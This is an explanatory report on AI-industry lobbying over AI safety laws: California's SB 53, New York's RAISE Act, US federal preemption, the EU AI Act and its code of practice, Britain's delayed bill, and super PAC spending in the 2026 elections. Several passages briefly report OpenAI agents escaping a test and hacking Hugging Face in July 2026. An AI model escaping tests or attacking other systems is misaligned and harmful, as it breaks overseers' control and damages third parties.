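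OpenAI's request was mostly unsuccessful. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to let companies meet state duties by following the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. SB 53 allows a state agency to accept federal rules for incident reporting, but only if they are at least as strict, and it does not accept the EU code. OpenAI also asked the state to spare start-ups. The higher revenue threshold is consistent with that request, but others had been asking for the same thing since 2024.

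Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so compliance would cost Anthropic little. The bill contained most of what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, but not liability after a catastrophe, which the company had called "the core of the proposal". In August 2024 Anthropic had also warned that if the law required only transparency, a company could publish a very weak safety plan and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53's penalties for breaking a plan only partly address this concern.

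Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 | Requests and other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Same computing threshold, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | OpenAI and others wanted to spare start-ups; trade groups and the expert report opposed a size test |
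| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No such ban | Anthropic had asked the state not to set safety standards; the experts emphasised transparency |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off | No such duty | Business opponents called it excessive |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | None | Opponents' concerns, against the experts' emphasis |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Anthropic asked for 15 days in 2024 |
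| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only | Anthropic asked to remove contractors in 2024 |
| Cloud customers | Cloud companies must check large buyers | No such duty | Anthropic asked to remove this in 2024 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Trade groups wanted lower penalties |

The two texts cast some doubt on the reason Newsom gave for his veto. He objected to selecting models by size, but later signed a law with the same computing threshold and an added revenue test. The duties changed much more than the scope, so he may have cared more about the audits, shutdown rule and liability than about which models the bill covered. He may also have changed his mind about thresholds, although his own experts had advised against judging developers by size.

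One of Wiener's September changes looked worse within a year. It limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. No disclosure rule applied when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Wiener's earlier, wider definition might have covered the incident.

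In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. OpenAI had already expanded its own monitoring, so the rule would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor that had not.

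### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it, and an AI industry super PAC later tried to keep Bores out of Congress. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

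A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed corrections, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its entire text with California's law, SB 53, according to MultiState. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the talks initially stalled, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill in December after legislators won some concessions. The National Law Review notes that the text she signed still contained the old thresholds because the agreed changes were in a separate bill. That bill became law in March 2026.

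| Clause | As the legislature passed it | California's SB 53, where Hochul started | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers spending over $100 million on computing power | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
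| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No such ban | No such ban |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and emergency services office | Attorney General and a new office in the financial regulator |

The new scope favours companies that have raised a lot of money but do not yet earn much. Such a company could spend $200 million training a model and avoid the heavier duties, which the original bill would have imposed on it.

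Hochul started from California's text, so the legislators were probably responsible for most of the provisions that are stricter in New York's law. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had called too short when it appeared in SB 1047. They also secured a higher penalty for repeat violations. Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the final law requires developers to disclose who owns them. The legislators also accepted a concession that California had not made, which lets a large developer argue in its defence that somebody else caused the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

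The companies' influence is harder to trace in New York than in California. By copying SB 53, Hochul also adopted the lower penalty and the revenue test that Wiener had accepted in California, so opponents did not have to win those points again in New York. But Hochul had her own reason to match California's law, because President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws only days earlier, and shared definitions weakened the complaint about a patchwork of rules.

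### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was a short passage in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill, and set no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for the ban, and Anthropic opposed it.

In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. This made it easier to include in a budget bill, which senators can pass without the usual 60 votes. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would threaten state laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate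 voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote was a clear defeat for the companies that had lobbied for the ban, but it exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost. The result shows how much harder it is to override state laws when governors and attorneys general of both parties defend them. The law firm Mintz (2025) thought California's new law might revive the campaign for federal rules that override the states.

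### The order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed again. On 11 December, Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also used the order to threaten some of the states' federal broadband funding, much as Cruz's text had done, and to direct White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules but leave child-safety laws alone.

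The order gave the companies less than the moratorium would have. State laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down, and a company that ignored one in the meantime risked a penalty. The order also didn't stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act, the first major state AI law to pass after the order, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Some of the companies had asked for preemption, but Trump had already promised to remove obstacles to AI development and wanted to stop Democratic states from setting national policy.

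### Preemption bills in 2026

By 2026 members of Congress were proposing to combine preemption with duties for developers. On 4 June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would pose less of a threat to state laws on how businesses use AI, for example in hiring, though lawyers would argue about the line between development and use.

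In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo an audit every six months. Wiener had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 nine months earlier, so the draft would have required more of developers than California did, and far more than OpenAI had offered in 2025.

The House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is one of them, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Critics also worried that states would lose their powers as soon as the law took effect, while the federal auditing system might take years to work. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

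Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. SB 1047 had also included a reasonable care requirement and a ban on dangerous releases, and its opponents had called it too strict for one state.

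The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models matches a request Anthropic made publicly in June. But senators had other reasons to want it. The government had just used export controls to force two models off the market on a doubtful legal basis, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. The draft's preemption clause matches what most large developers had wanted since 2025. By the time of the draft, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

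Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it will require testing and government approval for the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. He wrote the day after the election, when Democrats looked likely to have as many as 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required for most bills.

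Trump would still have to sign the bill, and in September he promised never to "stifle" AI. Hashim argues that the defeat may change Trump's mind and that companies will oppose regulation less openly to avoid angering the new Congress. This is possible, but it depends on Trump, who has reversed himself on AI before. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him, and the California and New York laws would remain in force. Companies that want those laws gone therefore have a reason to support a federal bill, even if it contains duties they dislike.

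## How the EU AI Act was softened and the UK bill delayed

Before adopting its AI Act in 2024, the European Union narrowed the law in several ways that developers had requested, and it has since postponed part of the law. In Britain, the Labour Party promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill as of December 2026. Companies put some of their requests in writing. Governments that hoped to attract AI companies or build up their own often wanted the same things.

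### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was "high-risk", so its provider would have to meet strict rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, has no single use, and the draft barely covered it. In 2022 European lawmakers considered amendments that could have put general-purpose systems in the high-risk category.

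Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* after TIME magazine obtained it through freedom of information requests. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company described its safeguards at length and worried that the amendments would cover all its general-purpose systems by default.

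Perrigo compared these requests with the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which was only its position for the final negotiations. The table compares the requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted | Did OpenAI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | A separate set of duties, heavier for models with systemic risk | Mostly |
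| Drop an amendment making realistic AI text and images high-risk, and rely on labelling | No such category; providers must mark AI-generated content | Yes |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people | Yes |
| Allow quick safety updates without a long official assessment | Substantial changes to high-risk systems need a new assessment, unless the provider planned them in advance | Little change from the 2021 draft |

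"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo about the dropped amendment. The same can fairly be said of most of OpenAI's requests. But OpenAI was largely defending the Commission's original approach against later amendments, so the officials who had written the draft probably needed little persuading. A big exception is the set of duties for models with systemic risk, which apply to OpenAI's best models however customers use them. OpenAI says it wrote the paper at policymakers' request and supported a separate category for these models.

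Google also told commissioners in the summer of 2022 that labelling general-purpose AI as high-risk could harm consumers and hamper innovation, according to TIME. Google and Microsoft both wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that use a model for something risky. These businesses are often much smaller than the model's developer. Microsoft also signed an industry letter arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI at all. That request failed. ChatGPT came out the same month as the letter, and leaving such systems out of the law soon became hard to defend.

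Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected to OpenAI's reasoning, telling Perrigo that the company boasted of its safety practices but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. Sam Altman's public statements were also inconsistent. In May 2023, about a week after he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

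### The attempt to replace binding duties

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments were close to agreeing on binding duties for "foundation models", then the usual term for large general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to block these duties. Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments had circulated a paper calling for codes of conduct with no penalties at first, which they called "mandatory self-regulation".

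Under the plan, developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, covering their intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A European body would draw up guidelines. The law itself would regulate AI systems and their uses, as Google and Microsoft had wanted in 2022. With no outside checks and no fines at first, a developer could have broken its code while risking little more than bad publicity. A group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November.

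The three governments lost on the main point. The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties for every general-purpose model and added more for the largest. The few models large enough for the heaviest duties were probably all American at the time. Parts of the deal still resemble the governments' paper. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission could not fine them until a year after the duties began.

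### Mistral and Cédric O

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, was the company most closely associated with the French position. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public that the Act should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying models. The three governments took much the same position in their paper.

Mistral had unusually good political connections. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, became an adviser and shareholder when the company started. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. That September the French government appointed O and Mensch to its committee on generative AI. French media later reported that shares O had bought for less than €200 were worth more than €20 million by the end of the year.

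France's transparency authority had restricted O's contacts with former government colleagues for three years, and he said he had respected the limits. But a rule against approaching ministers does little to limit a former official's influence when ministers ask him for advice.

The French government had its own reasons for its position, so the position can't be credited simply to O. President Emmanuel Macron wanted French companies that could compete with the Americans, and the state investment bank had put money into Mistral. Germany had the developer Aleph Alpha, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding. Italy had no comparable company but took the same side, which suggests that a general reluctance to burden industry mattered too. After the December deal, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

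Mistral did not get the exemption for models it had argued for. It benefited from the lighter duties for open-source models, but Hugging Face, GitHub and other open-source groups had also campaigned for those. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the Parliament were angry because the case for sparing Mistral had rested on Europe's need for an alternative to American technology companies.

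### The code of practice

Once the Act became law, the argument moved to the code of practice that fills in its details. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including developers, academics, publishers and charities, took part from September 2024 and commented on three drafts.

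Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that other participants had no equivalent access. They wrote that charities at the large meetings could do little more than vote online for the questions they wanted answered. Separate workshops have a practical justification, because only developers know whether a proposed test is feasible and they will not discuss their security in front of hundreds of people. However, nobody in those workshops could contradict what the developers said.

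The developers' strongest leverage was that signing the code was optional. The Commission knew that a code the biggest companies refused to sign would be close to useless. In February 2025 Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the draft "a step in the wrong direction" and objected to its rules on copyright and outside testing. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said his company would not sign it as it stood. Bloomberg reported in April that the US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

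The drafts became weaker in some places. The March 2025 version moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to those they could consider. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this was dangerous and undemocratic. The final code also dropped a measure on checking the copyright status of datasets obtained from others. It kept outside testing but allowed exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Google got part of what it had asked for on copyright and less on testing.

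The Commission published the code in July 2025, two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed, though Google still thought the code might slow down AI in Europe. Mistral's signature is striking after its 2023 campaign, but by 2025 the duties were law, and the code offered a recognised way to meet them.

Kaplan announced Meta's refusal on 18 July, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint is reasonable to raise, because a code is supposed to explain the law's duties, not add to them. Meta would also find it harder to follow the safety chapter, under which developers are expected to keep monitoring a model after release, because it publishes open-weight models that people can run on their own computers. Kaplan did not make this his main argument,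 but pointed to the European companies that were already asking for the Act itself to be delayed.

### The Digital Omnibus

In late June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called for a pause in applying the Act. On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause of any kind.

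On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, as part of a package of changes to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. A delay was defensible because companies were supposed to comply by following technical standards, which were not ready. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives this as the reason for the delay and adds that guidelines and national authorities were not in place either. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that more than half the members of the main committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies, though this does not show that they delayed the standards on purpose.

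National governments had also asked for more time. Sweden's prime minister suggested a pause in June 2025, and France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules the day before the Commission's proposal. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's weak competitiveness had impressed the Commission, also wanted those rules paused.

The US government also applied pressure. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Financial Times reported in early November that the Commission was considering a delay under pressure from the US government and large technology companies.

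The proposal then took eight months to become law. Talks failed at the end of April 2026, but negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May after a nine-hour session, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Parliament and national ministers adopted it in June, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports.

The companies got less than they had asked for in July 2025. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems used on their own, such as recruitment software, by 16 months, and for those built into regulated products by 12. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The amendment also eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but it added a ban on "nudification" apps that no company had requested. National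 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause.

The delays fit the requests of European industry and of France and Germany better than Washington's. The delayed high-risk rules fall mostly on businesses that build or use AI for hiring, lending, medical devices or machinery, and many of those are European. American pressure would have had its clearest effect on the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, but those duties were not delayed. Trump's tariff threats may still have made the Commission keener to announce some concession.

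### Labour's promise of a British law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

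In November 2024 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within the next year. It would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements with the government into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The plan was modest, since it would mostly have required companies to do what they had already promised.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright. Kyle left the post in September. Parliament's next session began in 2026, and by December the government had still not committed to a bill.

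### Investment, Washington and copyright

The wish to attract investment is the easiest explanation to document, because ministers expressed it openly. The government published a plan in January 2025 to expand the use of AI and build more data centres. In September, during a state visit by Trump, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. A reputation for light regulation was part of what Britain offered investors. It is less clear that the bill would have deterred them, since most of this money was for data centres and the bill concerned the testing of models.

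The change of US administration also affected the bill. Labour wrote its manifesto when Joe Biden was president and the US had a mandatory reporting rule for AI developers. In February 2025, a month after Trump took office, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at the Paris summit. The British government denied following the American lead there. The Guardian's sources said that month that ministers were delaying the bill partly to align with the new administration.

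The copyright dispute made any AI bill harder to pass. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers objected strongly. The House of Lords voted several times to amend an unrelated data bill so that developers would have to disclose their training material, and the government only got the bill through in June 2025. An AI bill would have given peers another chance to add the duty. Ministers chose to deal with safety and copyright together, so the relatively uncontroversial safety measures had to wait for the copyright ones.

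Company lobbying is the hardest explanation to test, because no one can tell from the records of ministers' meetings whether anyone asked for the delay. The companies' requests on copyright are much better documented. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both told the government that they wanted a broader copyright exception for AI training than the one it had proposed, but they have not got it. Developers benefited from the absence of a safety law, but ministers had enough reasons to wait without being asked.

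### The bill under Andy Burnham

Pressure for a law grew quickly after the attack on Hugging Face, which came in the month Burnham took office. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

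The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that Britain effectively had such a ban already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on copyrighted work in Britain without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids it to train a model, and it can avoid that risk by buying licences.

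Copyright law is also a poor substitute for a safety law because companies can train their models abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British customers use frontier models that American companies trained in America, and copyright law doesn't make those models safer.

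Within days Narayan sounded more open to legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he announced no frontier AI bill but said the government might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The government was considering, for example, how to identify and report near misses involving AI.

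A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, ministers could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier and use the power on it. Smith opposes the clause and objects that Parliament had hardly any time to examine it. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented it as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Much would depend on those regulations, but even on a generous reading the clause falls well short of the manifesto, because it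 would cover developers based on how important their customers are rather than how dangerous their models are.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to test models or stop their release, the absence of mandatory incident reporting, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee recommends combining several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of its 11 members belong to the governing party.

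On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that countries must urgently agree to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had just confirmed that hackers, probably using AI, had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. He offered four principles, including independent verification, but did not promise legislation. Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws."

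### Whether a law would cost Britain access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's fullest defence of its position. He said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. His main argument was that a British law might lead companies to withhold their best models from the country (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials similarly feared that a new regulator would cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

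The June order against Anthropic's models showed that the fear has some basis. Britain has no frontier developer of its own to fall back on, and Narayan told Parliament in October that the country had been negotiating with both the developers and Washington to keep the institute's access.

The available figures only modestly support Reynolds. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, which has the AI Act. Regulation may explain some or all of the difference of four percentage points, but the great majority of models reached Europe on time. The Commission also obtained an agreement on access to Anthropic's Mythos while the Act's duties were in force. A British law might be riskier than the European one because Britain is a smaller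 market, so a company would lose less by leaving it.

Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law, although South Korea has one. He presumably meant that one country's law would not work, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU relies on the same principle.

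The leading developers had not asked for this caution, at least in public. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), citing Wired, reports that in October representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged British parliamentarians to regulate AI. A sceptic could reply that companies risk little by asking for a law that ministers have already ruled out. The companies' sincerity would be easier to judge if they promised to keep releasing their models in Britain under a binding law, because that would remove the main reason Reynolds gives for not having one.

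## Election spending by AI companies, executives and investors

AI investors, executives and employees put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 US congressional elections. Two rival groups, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of it, and their most expensive contest was for a seat in Manhattan.

### From donor to advertisement

US law limits what a person can give to a candidate for Congress and bans companies from giving anything, but neither rule applies to donations to a super PAC. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies may spend as much as they like on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. A lower court soon extended this reasoning to donations to super PACs, so a single investor can give one $25 million.

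A super PAC must publish its donors' names, but some nonprofits that also campaign usually do not have to. A donor can therefore stay anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC, because the super PAC's report names only the nonprofit. Critics call money given this way "dark money". Public First's Democratic super PAC raised $20.7 million by the end of September 2026, including about $15.4 million from the group's own nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*.

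The super PAC then pays consultants to make advertisements and buy airtime. It must report large purchases within a day or two and name the candidate it supports or opposes. The advertisements mostly leave out AI and focus on immigration, Donald Trump and health care, as Particle News reports, because those subjects sway more voters.

Nonprofits can also advertise directly. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, draws on a WIRED investigation of Leading the Future's nonprofit. WIRED found that the nonprofit had sought left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram for advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them.

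### What Fairshake showed in 2024

AI donors copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake is a group of super PACs that gets most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz, which also invests in AI. It has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, and its advertisements usually do not mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

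In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee and was sceptical of crypto. After he lost, Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway.

Fairshake also advertised a 91% success rate. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it achieved this by spreading small sums across many candidates who were almost certain to win. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Brown ran again and won, although the industry spent $64 million against him.

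Such a record can still frighten a legislator whom no super PAC has ever attacked. If she sponsors an AI bill, few voters will choose her because of it, but a group with $30 million may spend several million dollars on advertisements about a weakness of hers unrelated to AI. She loses nothing by dropping the bill, and the group then has no need to spend the money. The threat works only if she believes it, so a super PAC has reason to make an example of somebody and to boast about its win rate.

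*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". The signal can also be encouraging, since Public First wants legislators to know somebody will defend them if they take on the industry.

### Leading the Future

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It supports a single, light set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* notes that the network shares a strategist with Fairshake and has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats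 and American Mission for Republicans.

The network said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs have disclosed only about $81 million. Gifts to the nonprofit and unpaid pledges could account for the difference.

By the autumn the network was losing donors. It reported no new donations for July to September, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted his donation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had helped found the network, so employees had reason to see it as their company's project even though the money was Brockman's own.

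### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group, and each runs a super PAC for his own party. The group wants more transparency from AI companies, export controls on AI chips and rules for the most serious risks. It opposes preemption unless Congress sets a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

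Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that they "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

Public First could easily have kept to this condition. Filings up to the end of September show that the nonprofit passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. The group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. But the condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the education work, other donors' money becomes available for elections. The public does not know who most of those other donors are.

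Some Anthropic money went to elections openly, as personal donations. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's lead super PAC, and five employees together gave another $2.15 million, according to Transformer's *Public First*. Anthropic has also set up an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

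### Meta's committees and the inauguration

Meta ran its own committees and focused them on state politics, where legislators had passed the AI laws it disliked. It put $45 million into the largest, the American Technology Excellence Project. A reported $65 million for newer committees probably includes that $45 million.

Two smaller Meta committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. The website *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* found that Meta's four committees had spent only about $1.9 million by June and listed the two biggest as dormant. Even if it isn't spending, a committee with $45 million may worry state legislators.

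Before any of these groups existed, Meta, Google and Nvidia each donated $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural committee, and Sam Altman gave $1 million personally. The law sets no limit on such gifts. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter campaign finance rules, calls Trump's inaugural fundraising an invitation to corporate bribery. But companies in many other industries also gave, and $1 million is a trivial sum for Nvidia, so the donors may have wanted mainly to avoid standing out by giving nothing.

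### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, announced in October 2025 that he would run for Congress in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June 2026 Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat. Leading the Future made him its first big target.

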